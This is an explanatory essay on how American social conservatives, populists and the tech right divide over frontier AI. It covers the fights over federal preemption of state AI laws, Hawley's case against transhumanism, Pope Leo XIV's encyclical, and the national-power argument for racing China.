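# Social conservatives and frontier AI: a threat to the human person or a source of national power?

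## Who is on each side, and how did state AI laws divide them?

American conservatives disagree about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly about frontier AI. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Social conservatives, many of them Catholic or evangelical, put faith, family and inherited moral limits ahead of economic growth, and they tend to distrust these models. Populists such as Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Donald Trump who hosts the podcast "War Room," also distrust them, because they want to defend workers and local communities against large companies and elites. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want companies to build AI quickly and under few rules.

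Much of the open fighting since 2025 has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, on top of hundreds of laws from earlier years. Congress had passed very little AI legislation, so a federal ban on state rules would have left AI companies with few rules of any kind.

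### Three camps and a short alliance

In August 2026, Luke Nicastro sorted the right into three camps in The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. The Skeptics come mostly from the religious and populist right. They fear for jobs, children and local communities, distrust the power of a few unaccountable companies, and favor measures such as limits on minors' access to chatbots. Nicastro counts Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri among them, along with two more conventional Republicans, Gov. Ron DeSantis of Florida and Gov. Spencer Cox of Utah. The techno-optimists expect cures for diseases and very fast growth, and many believe that any hesitation could let China dominate the century. They are the smallest camp, but they have money and a presence at the top of government. Their best-known members include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the investor who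 served as Trump's AI czar.

Nearly all elected Republicans fall between the two groups. They are pro-business and wary of regulation, and many have thought little about AI. They usually side with the optimists while offering minor concessions, such as asking data centers to pay extra for power. Nicastro places Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas in this middle group and credits him with a real attempt to balance competing interests. Cruz also led the Senate campaign to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, so the boundary between the middle and the optimists is evidently loose.

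For a few months in 2025, skeptics and optimists seemed able to work together. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, recalls Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Sundar Pichai lined up behind Trump at his second inauguration. In February 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the alliance a program, arguing that technology could help families by making it easier to work from home, cutting the cost of education and promoting wholesome content online. The Department of Government Efficiency was a second common project, with engineers shrinking an administrative state that conservatives had complained about for decades.

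A year later, Ehrett declared the alliance over. The administration was following tech priorities, while social conservatives watched access to abortion pills expand, online gambling spread and a new eugenics gain ground in Silicon Valley. Ehrett argued that the break was inevitable because the two sides hold rival views of what a human person is, and that the rush to build AI forced the conflict into the open.

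"Inevitable" is a strong word for that evidence. Several of the grievances have little to do with AI and would look much the same if social conservatives had lost a contest for influence to richer people. The hostility also has a more ordinary explanation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, traced it to the belief, which he thinks was accurate for a long time, that tech companies colluded to silence conservatives. Ball was speaking to Tina Nguyen of The Verge, whose *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* describes the moment when the quarrel became obvious.

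In September 2025, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, compared tech founders to the Founding Fathers at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual gathering of the intellectual right around Trump. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, then told him that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism." Miller described the industry's people as secular, globalist transhumanists. (Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death.) He said they wanted mass unemployment followed by government payments to everyone, and regarded humanity as a mere "bootloader" for superintelligence.

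Sankar agreed that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with faith in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at nearly any mental task. But Sankar argued that the technology did not make a transhumanist future inevitable. Sankar described AI as a tool for enterprising Americans and a way to promote American values abroad.

Miller and Sankar were partly arguing about different things, because Sankar answered a charge about what the builders believe and intend by discussing what other people might do with the product. His reply works only if users and governments, rather than the builders, end up deciding how the country deploys AI. Ball complained to Nguyen that conservatives could reason together about safer chatbots for children, but not if the real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists."

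Nguyen reports that almost nobody at the conference took Sankar's side. Bannon drew applause for saying that Silicon Valley should not make decisions for the American people, and Hawley attacked transhumanism from the main stage. In WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Brad Littlejohn, who then worked at the conservative think tank American Compass, gave a more nuanced account. He pointed out that a speaker may denounce a business model or an ideology without denouncing the technology, which politics can still steer. He also noted that the tech executives were dining with the president at the White House on the day of Hawley's speech. The conference drew activists and staff members, so its mood is poor evidence about conservatives at large but better evidence about the people who write conservative policy. Those people have kept arguing. In September 2026, at a Dallas forum for the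 new American right, the AI critic Joe Allen shared the stage with the tech investor Joe Lonsdale and warned of "algorithmic immigrants" hatching in data centers. Smith (2026) reported the evening under the headline *AI loses a Dallas debate*.

### The moratorium of 2025

The two sides were already deeply divided in the Senate before Miller confronted Sankar. In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The bill was moving through reconciliation, a Senate procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with little bearing on the budget. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional federal broadband grants, according to the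 law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy.

Cruz argued that state regulation would hold back the market. The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios agreed, and the measure was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed it. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states already had good AI rules, and some disliked the threat to popular internet grants.

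Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to save state laws on children's online safety and privacy. Gross (2025), in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, reports that Blackburn and Cruz worked out a compromise over the last weekend of June that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those that protect children or limit deepfakes. Blackburn withdrew her support about a day later, saying that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," and that Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections of its own. Cruz answered that the deal did protect children and artists, that Trump supported it, and that "outside interests" had killed it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports both statements.

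In the early hours of July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that removed the moratorium from the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz ended up backing the amendment too, remarking that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter," and once he had given up, the moratorium's other supporters had no reason to go on record. Still, Cruz could not hold enough Republicans, even with the White House staff and the industry's biggest companies behind the measure. The budget bill then passed 51 to 50, on Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote, so even a few defections mattered.

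### Orders, lawsuits and Republican states

Supporters tried again within months. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defense bill. This time Trump campaigned for it himself. Quinlan quotes his post calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warning that China would otherwise catch up. To appeal to conservatives, Trump also complained that some states were forcing "Woke AI" on developers. DeSantis and Gov. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas publicly opposed the plan, arguing that it favored large technology companies and left families exposed. Congress left the ban out of the final defense bill.

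Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off part of the federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so this one works through lawsuits and funding. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group with no stake in the conservative quarrel, has argued at every step that the president lacks the power to do more. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the administration's steps. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which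 federal law would override a statute like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

Colorado is governed by Democrats, and it had by then replaced its act with a weaker one, after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Republican states were a more delicate matter for the White House, because several of them were legislating as well:

| State | What Republicans enacted or attempted |
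|---|---|
| Texas | A June 2025 law, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The attorney general enforces it. |
| Utah | A 2024 law requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer asks; a 2025 law regulates mental-health chatbots. In 2026 Rep. Doug Fiefia proposed that frontier developers publish safety and child-protection plans. |
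| Florida | In December 2025 DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" that included parental controls over minors' use of chatbots. |

The Texas law came from Cruz's own state, about a week before the Senate vote. The White House's December order exempted child-safety laws from the state measures it would ask Congress to override, a concession to people like Blackburn. But in February 2026 the White House sent Utah's senators a memo opposing Fiefia's bill outright, although the bill came from a Republican and dealt partly with children. The difference seems to be that the administration would accept rules about what chatbots do with minors, but not state-imposed duties on the companies that develop frontier models.

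### What Bannon and the Trump allies asked for

In May 2026 the populists took their case to the president in a letter from Humans First, a conservative group led by the longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed it. Its main demand, published by Axios in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), is mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before companies deploy them. The letter compares AI with nuclear systems and aviation, and warns specifically about help with designing bioweapons, break-ins to critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets. It also objects to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

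Around three dozen of the signatures came from church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies among the signatories, alongside Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years and worries mainly about human extinction.

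The letter also complicates the idea that the populists stand for states' rights. After helping to defeat a federal ban on state AI laws, they now wanted a federal license for AI models, which would give Washington considerable new power. The two positions are consistent only if the aim was to put some public authority, whether state or federal, above the companies.

The prevailing view inside the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light, and even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval. Trump had been preparing an order for a voluntary scheme but called it off on May 21 because he didn't want to weaken America's advantage, according to The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism*. That essay seeks a middle position between the camps. It supports human judgment in high-stakes decisions and local consent for data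 centers, and it warns against a "safety bureaucracy" as firmly as against leaving everything to markets. On June 2 Trump signed an order under which companies that choose to take part give the government their most advanced models 30 days before release. The order forbids mandatory licensing, The American Conservative reported. The signers therefore got a testing program, but not the mandatory one that had been central to their request.

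### One standard or fifty

Preemption returned to Congress two days later, this time paired with federal rules, when Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, joined them. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observed that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

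In July the same members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could keep their protections for minors, their general laws, and their rules for those who deploy or use AI. The bill would also let the federal government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). These powers would partly meet the demands in the Humans First letter, but the bill would not require approval before release.

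Republican sponsors Franklin and Obernolte argue in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) for clear national rules that would apply to only a handful of companies. Their argument has some force because a frontier model is the same product in every state, and a company will not readily train separate versions for Utah and Illinois. The large state with the strictest rule may therefore end up setting it for the whole country, and conservatives have grounds to expect that state to be California.

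Conservative defenders of state laws, including Blackburn in 2025, reply that a state can act when Congress will not, and that families should not have to wait. Brendan Steinhauser, a signer of the Humans First letter who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, applied the argument to the June draft: "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." The argument was very strong against the moratorium, because Congress proposed to replace state laws with nothing. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which supplies federal rules and spares the laws on minors that social conservatives care about most. The frontier laws at risk are mainly those of Democratic states. The remaining worry is partly about drafting. If a state orders changes to a model to protect children, a court might decide that the state has imposed an obligation on a developer, and the law would then depend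 entirely on the exemption for minors.

The bill moved slowly. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November 3 elections, which *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) describes as upending Republican plans for preemption. On November 19, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast notes that nobody has settled who would decide which laws count as more protective.

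A floor is close to what Steinhauser asked for, and social conservatives may get it from a Democratic Congress after a Republican one failed to provide it. It would also protect California's laws and remove much of what the tech right hoped to gain from a federal bill. Trump can still veto it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to favor light-touch legislation. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible but do not expect the patchwork of state laws to end.

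### What Republican voters tell pollsters

On regulation, Republican voters appear closer to the skeptics than to the White House. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, or develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules. The poll's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on technological competition with China and had no obvious reason to want that answer. The Pew Research Center, which does not advocate on the issue, asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half of Republicans and those who lean Republican were more concerned than excited, nearly the same share as among Democrats.

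Advocates' polls show similar results but need to be read more carefully. The Future of Life Institute released a survey of Republican voters in May 2026, the same week that the Humans First letter became public. Fortune (2026) reports that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that "pose a national security threat." The second question presupposes that the models are dangerous, and few voters of any party would oppose blocking a threat to national security. The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for pro-family technology policy, has published polling under the heading that Trump voters in red states oppose "AI accelerationism," and Ehrett relies on it to claim that the public and its government could hardly be further apart. However, voters can tell a pollster they favor rules without giving anything up,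 and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith point out that AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 campaign.

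## Why do religious and traditionalist conservatives see a threat to the human person?

Religious conservatives share many left-wing Americans' worries about lost jobs and overly powerful companies, but they add a claim about what a human being is. In Christian thought, the human person is an embodied creature made in God's image, whose worth does not depend on ability or output. If that is right, a technology can degrade people even while it makes them richer, so promising faster growth does not address the objection.

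### Hawley's case against transhumanism

Sen. Josh Hawley turned this idea into a political argument on September 4, 2025, in his speech to the National Conservatism Conference. Hawley opened with Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who finds a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent and goes home mortal. Much of the speech is closer to a sermon than a proof, but its reasoning runs in four steps:

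1. Human dignity is inseparable from human limits. People are creatures and not gods, and their frailty teaches them humility, perseverance and compassion.
2. Transhumanism despises those limits. It therefore despises the common man, who lives by his body and his labor.
3. AI serves transhumanist aims "whatever its boosters may believe," because it takes work from ordinary people and hands power to a small elite.
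4. The American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, so it cannot accept AI on those terms.

For the second step, Hawley relies mainly on Julian Huxley, the British biologist and eugenicist who championed transhumanism in 1957. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings," and Hawley took this to mean that only an elite would rise. That reading is harsh, since Huxley wrote in the same essay that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity." But Huxley also wanted policy to aim at the "quality of people," and Hawley had reason to ask who would judge it.

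The third step is weaker. Hawley spent much of the speech on what Silicon Valley believes, then claimed that AI would have transhumanist effects regardless of belief. If so, the material on Huxley and on billionaires sleeping in pressure chambers is irrelevant, and Hawley has to show the effects directly. He said that smartphones and social media have already moved power and personal data to a few companies, that AI will put millions out of work, including truckers and taxi drivers, and that genetically modified "perfect" humans will rule over imperfect ones. The first two would be serious harms, but they are not specifically transhumanist. Power looms, which had nothing to do with transhumanism, also ruined handloom weavers. A genetic caste system would be transhumanist, but Hawley did not explain how chatbots or self-driving trucks would produce one.

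A better version of Hawley's argument starts from the companies' stated goals. Gregory Conti, a political theorist at Princeton, noted in Compact in July 2026 that the major AI companies remain committed to building a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." A company with that goal will probably build products that replace workers, whether or not its engineers hope to upload their minds. This version supports the claim about work without relying on the claim about immortality. Hawley also qualified his argument, conceding that the current course is "only one possible future" and that government could change it. His conclusion is then about how the country directs AI, and a listener could accept it without a view on transhumanism.

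### Is the enemy real, and what about the benefits?

Some conservatives thought Hawley had picked the wrong enemy. *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia*, published in The American Conservative the same month, called transhumanism "a fringe notion" that Hawley was using as a substitute for communism to sell union-friendly regulation to the right. It argued that rich men who chase eternal youth are odd but mostly harmless, and that they did not open the border or impose racial quotas. It also described automation as a benefit, because robots that pick fruit would reduce the demand for migrant labor.

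How fringe transhumanism is depends partly on how it is defined. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute had defined it for the conference as the belief that technology can raise human capacities beyond their current limits, which a great many doctors and engineers share. *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), from Hawley's office, describes the ideology as aiming to concentrate power in a small elite. Few people would admit to that aim, so defining transhumanism this way settles in advance whether it is fringe.

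Hawley's defenders can reply that an idea held by few people still matters a great deal if those people run the leading laboratories. Wolfgang (2026), in *Pope Leo*, quotes Rayan Krishnan, who heads a San Francisco company that tests AI models, as saying that people in the industry talk "matter-of-factly" about building "a machine God." One executive's impression cannot show how common the belief is, but it suggests that conservatives did not invent it. The critic and Hawley both expect machines to replace a great deal of human labor, but they disagree about whether the country should welcome this.

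James Pethokoukis, who writes a pro-growth newsletter, objected that Hawley had ignored what AI might do for people. In *Luddite's lament*, Pethokoukis (2025) recalled a 2019 op-ed in which Hawley mourned the age of the Moon landing and asked for innovation that would cure diseases, transform travel and reach the stars. AI might help with all of these, yet Hawley was now calling it a plot against working people. The objection is largely fair to the speech, which mentions cures mainly as something that deluded billionaires promise. Hawley did allow that AI could make workers more productive, and he responded to the promise of growth by asking who would receive the gains. But a cure for cancer would also help truckers, and Hawley did not try to explain why medicine may push back human limits if those limits are a reason to oppose AI.

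### Leo XIV on limits and power

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) released on May 25, Pope Leo XIV (2026) grants that it is right to relieve suffering but argues that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them" (paragraph 118). Through illness, loss and failure, people learn compassion and find that they need one another and God (119). Leo also makes a distinction that Hawley left out, between using technology within a human-centered life and treating the human being as something to surpass, which makes it easier to accept that some lives are less worthy (117). This is a claim about a tendency, so it can hold even if some transhumanists value all lives equally. Leo's test looks to the vision behind a technology, so it would not settle whether to approve a drug that slowed ageing, which would both relieve suffering and remove a limit.

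Leo comes closer to the populists on power. He writes in paragraph 5 that the state largely guided innovation in the past, but that private and often transnational companies with more resources than many governments now mainly drive it. He argues that such power tends to escape public oversight (95) and to grow among those who already have money, expertise and data (108). He has the same concern even about efforts to give AI good values, because the people who control the systems would choose those values (107). He asks for law, independent oversight and, at times, "a slower pace in adopting AI" (106).

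The phrase that attracted the most attention, to "disarm" AI, appears in paragraph 110. Leo explains that this means freeing AI from a mentality of armed competition, in which companies and countries race for larger datasets and stronger algorithms in order to dominate. He adds that disarming "does not mean rejecting technology." In this paragraph he describes an attitude and a distribution of power, but he does not explain how one competitor could stop racing without losing to another.

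Leo and Hawley also differ over what kind of thing AI is. Two weeks after the encyclical, Hawley called it "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" in his op-ed *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026). Leo agrees that technology is not inherently evil, but holds that in practice it "is never neutral," because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it (9). In his view, every system embodies choices about what to measure, what to ignore and how to classify people. If those choices treat some lives as less worthy, the system is at fault even before anyone misuses it (104).

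If AI is a neutral tool, lawmakers can concentrate on its uses. They can punish a company whose chatbot coaches a child toward self-harm, make data centers pay for their own power, and leave the design of models to engineers. If Leo is right that AI is not neutral, such laws come too late, and someone with public authority has to examine training data, design goals and the people who set them. Hawley's positions do not fit very well with his description of AI as a neutral tool. In 2025 he wanted the government to inspect all frontier systems, which makes more sense if design matters. He also claims that AI advances transhumanism whatever its boosters believe, which is hard to square with neutrality. He may say "for good or for ill" simply to avoid being called a Luddite again.

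### How American conservatives received the encyclical

The reception on the right was mixed, and warmer toward Leo's account of the person than toward his politics. In *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, Flores (2026) reported in June that the letter was entering discussions of child safety and labor rules in Congress and the states. Her evidence came from Catholic policy experts who work to bring the letter into those discussions, including a senior official of the bishops' conference.

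Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, expressed both sides of the divided response in *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026). He called the critique of transhumanism his favorite part, but warned that large companies would help write any rules on "ethics" and use them to shut out smaller rivals, further concentrating the power that Leo deplores seeing concentrated. Richards also called mass unemployment "at best, a conjecture" that politicians could exploit, though Leo is more careful than this implies and writes of a legitimate fear "in some contexts" (151). The warning about large companies is harder to dismiss, but its force depends on the rule. Licensing every developer would favor incumbents, while duties on only the few largest companies, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors propose, would not obviously do so.

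*‘The Grand Humbling’*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter devoted to the pope, collected other critics' responses from posts and interviews that week. David Sacks warned that governments would use their powers over AI for surveillance. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum complained of papal "tech editorializing," while Vice President JD Vance called the document "very profound." Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, argued that people are building machines that will surpass them in the kinds of thought they most prize, and that Leo avoids this "grand humbling" by insisting that AI cannot really think or understand.

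Ball has identified a claim that Leo's argument does not need. In paragraph 99, Leo says that AI systems only imitate intelligence and do not understand what they produce. Richards defends the same view with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese gives fluent answers in it by following rules for manipulating the characters. Philosophers have disputed that argument for more than forty years. But if human worth does not depend on ability, a machine that did understand would not reduce it, so the Christian case can hold even if Leo and Richards are wrong about machine minds.

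Some critics found Leo too mild. According to Letters from Leo, Matthew Walther, the editor of the Catholic magazine The Lamp, called AI "unambiguously evil" and wanted resistance. Among ordinary social conservatives, the argument was partly about vocabulary. Catholic Answers' *Hot Takes on Pope Leo and AI* noted that "common good" and "solidarity" are old Catholic terms and that using them does not make a pope a socialist. Wolfgang, who runs a family-policy group in Connecticut, conceded that Leo mentions abortion and euthanasia only once, but found a pro-life ethic throughout the letter, especially where Leo rejects ranking lives by usefulness. Not all anti-abortion activists saw the connection. In November 2026, after losses in ballot measures, Camosy (2026) was still urging them to take up the subject in *It's Time for Pro-Lifers to Engage the AI Revolution*.

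### Evangelical statements

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, addressed AI well before Leo did. In April 2019 its Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, whose signers said that no one should assign technology "human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency." They also rejected using AI as a reason to move toward "lives of pure leisure," even if society became rich enough to afford them. In June 2023 delegates to the denomination's annual meeting in New Orleans adopted a resolution that called for engaging with AI in hope "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection."

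The tone is calmer than Hawley's and the content is less specific, and neither text condemns the companies or asks for a pause. A May 2025 letter to Trump from the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez went further. They supported the rapid development of tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. A conservative who takes that position could answer Pethokoukis by welcoming medical AI while still opposing such machines, provided that companies can build medical AI without building them too.

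### Why a basic income cannot replace work

The Baptists' remark about leisure belongs to an older argument that work is a vocation, or calling. Hawley attributes the idea to the Puritans and uses it to argue against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that some technology executives propose for a world with too few jobs. On this view, work lets people support a family, contribute to a community and feel that they have earned their place, while a basic income supplies only money. In the 2025 speech Hawley added that God gave Adam and Eve work in the beginning, which makes it part of human nature and not merely a response to scarcity.

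Leo XIV accepts most of this. Aid may be necessary in emergencies, he writes, but the goal is for each person to live with dignity through his or her own work (149), and a rich society that employs only a small fraction of its people would leave the others in "forced inactivity" (154). He wants companies that automate to take verifiable steps to protect employment and retraining (156). But Leo is more open to income support than Hawley is. He lists "progressive redistribution" among the tools of a fair transition (153), and says that where work shrinks, societies must make sure the unemployed can still take part in public life (154).

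The argument shows that money is not enough, but it does not prove Hawley's stronger claim that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem, since a man with neither work nor income is worse off than one who lacks only work. It also tends to treat a paid job as the only kind of work. Leo counts reading to a child and keeping an old person company among the acts by which people learn to care for one another (114), and a basic income might give families more time for both. Hawley also twice dismissed sweeping the floor of a data center as no vocation. The Puritans would have disagreed, as would the Anglican poet George Herbert, who wrote in 1633 that a servant who sweeps a room for God's sake makes the action fine.

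Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, made a secular version of the case in *The Once and Future Worker* (2018). He argued that policy should aim first at a labor market in which workers can support strong families and communities. He opposed a basic income and proposed a wage subsidy, which supplements low pay with public money and so rewards taking a job. But Cass disputed the idea that automation is the enemy, because wages can rise over time only if each worker produces more. His argument is hard to reconcile with Hawley's proposal that only humans should drive cars and trucks, and fits better with Hawley's wish for AI that multiplies labor. It depends on machines continuing to need workers beside them, which would be in doubt if a system outperformed people at most jobs.

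### Liberty and machines that imitate persons

Traditionalists also argue that AI threatens liberty, which they see as more than a wide choice of products. In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, Hawley (2026) borrows the idea of a liberty to do only what is "good, just, and honest" from John Winthrop, the Puritan governor of Massachusetts. Patrick Deneen, a leading postliberal political theorist at Notre Dame, had made the philosophical case for such a view in *Why Liberalism Failed* (2018). Postliberals hold that politics should serve a shared good and not mainly individual choice.

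In a chapter on technology, Deneen argues that classical and Christian writers understood liberty as self-government, which people learn by mastering their appetites. In his account, liberalism redefined liberty as the absence of restraint, and people then used technology to escape the restraints of nature, place and one another. They gained great power over nature but felt helpless before their own inventions. Deneen contrasts them with the Amish, who ask whether a device will strengthen or weaken their community before they permit it. The Amish show that a society can refuse a technology, but they live in small communities with a common faith and the authority to discipline members. Most conservatives who admire them would be alarmed if the federal government tried to apply the same test to 340 million people.

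Ross Douthat, a Catholic conservative who writes for The New York Times, addressed households more than governments in his April 2025 column *An Age of Extinction Is Coming*. He compared the digital age to an evolutionary bottleneck, with AI as its latest stage, and predicted that customs, churches, languages and even nations would disappear if people kept them up only from habit. He argued that people who want them to survive must choose them deliberately, for instance by marrying, having children and practicing a religion. This advice does not depend on Congress, which makes it easier to follow than Deneen's but less useful against a company.

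Conti argues in Compact that individual choice may be too weak a safeguard. By his account, roughly two in three American mobile phone owners did not have a smartphone around 2011. Congress never required anyone to buy one, yet many jobs and schools are now effectively closed to people without them. Conti expects AI to spread in the same way, and thinks its effects will be worse because it imitates persons. He objects to "anthropomorphic AI," meaning models that mimic human personality, emotion and patterns of thought. Classical and Christian philosophers, he writes, distinguished human beings by their relationship to the word, so a machine with command of language is not just another appliance.

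Conti gives the example of finding letters from a dead grandmother. They are precious because the words are hers. If she might have used Gemini, Google's chatbot, the reader could never be sure they were, and would lose access to a real person. He thinks the same doubt now applies to essays, legal briefs and wedding vows. Ghostwriters and greeting cards raised it long ago, but ghostwriters were expensive and the cards were obvious, and most private letters were not in doubt.

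In The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, Yuval Levin found a related gap in the encyclical. According to Letters from Leo, he complained that Leo defined AI mostly by what it lacks and never quite dealt with its breakthrough in language. Conti does deal with it, but this somewhat weakens his position. If human beings are special because they alone have language, machines that use it have already made them less special. The Christian doctrine that worth comes from God is less vulnerable to this objection, though it offers less help in deciding what to do about the letters.

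Conti would limit the spread of AI that competes with human writers and artists, and end the pursuit of superintelligence. He argues that conservatives, who distrust regulators, cannot consistently let AI advance and hope for good regulation later. He writes that "the appropriate conservative response is rejection, not regulatory fiddling." But officials would also have to enforce a ban, and decide which programs imitate persons and which only answer questions. Conti can reply that a ban leaves officials less discretion than a licensing system, and he points to human cloning, which law and social convention have kept rare. But cloning requires a laboratory and a willing mother, while anyone with a phone can use a language model.

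## Why do other conservatives put national power first, and does their argument hold?

A ban like Conti's would bind companies in California but not their rivals in Hangzhou and Beijing, and the tech right bases its case on that difference. Marc Andreessen made an early version of the argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not. His strategy, "We win, they lose," came from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union.

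### The case for building fast

The Trump administration adopted this view in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, whose introduction describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* attributes the plan to Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

Sacks said that the country "must win the AI race" to stay ahead of its rivals in wealth and military strength, as Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) reported. According to the White House's AI Action Plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* quotes that passage with approval and adds that "putting America First means ensuring America is first in AI."

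Two more premises turn this into a case for building fast and against regulation. The first is that China will build advanced AI whatever America does, so American restraint would only change who gets there first. The second is that rules slow developers down. The plan describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and recommends that federal funding take account of each state's climate for AI (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

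Supporters also tell religious and family-minded voters that some country will shape AI, which answers children's questions and helps governments watch their citizens, and that families and churches will be safer if that country has a First Amendment. Andreessen wrote that Beijing sees AI as a means of "authoritarian population control." Even The American Conservative, in its essay criticizing both camps, warned that retreat would hand the future to "rivals who do not share our constitutional traditions."

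The fear has a solid basis. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghur Muslims, and found that it flagged people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm." But Xinjiang is better evidence of what the Chinese government wants than of what an American lead would prevent. The police built that system from checkpoints, cameras and databases years before ChatGPT, and a better American model would have done little for the Uyghurs. An American lead could matter more in a military confrontation, or in countries still choosing whose AI to adopt. At home it protects families from a foreign government but not from American companies, which are the source of most of what Hawley and Conti complain about.

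### How long is the American lead?

China's best models trail America's by "several months or more," according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. In June 2025 Sacks put the gap at three to six months. America could lose a lead that short in one bad year, which gives the tech right's urgency some support.

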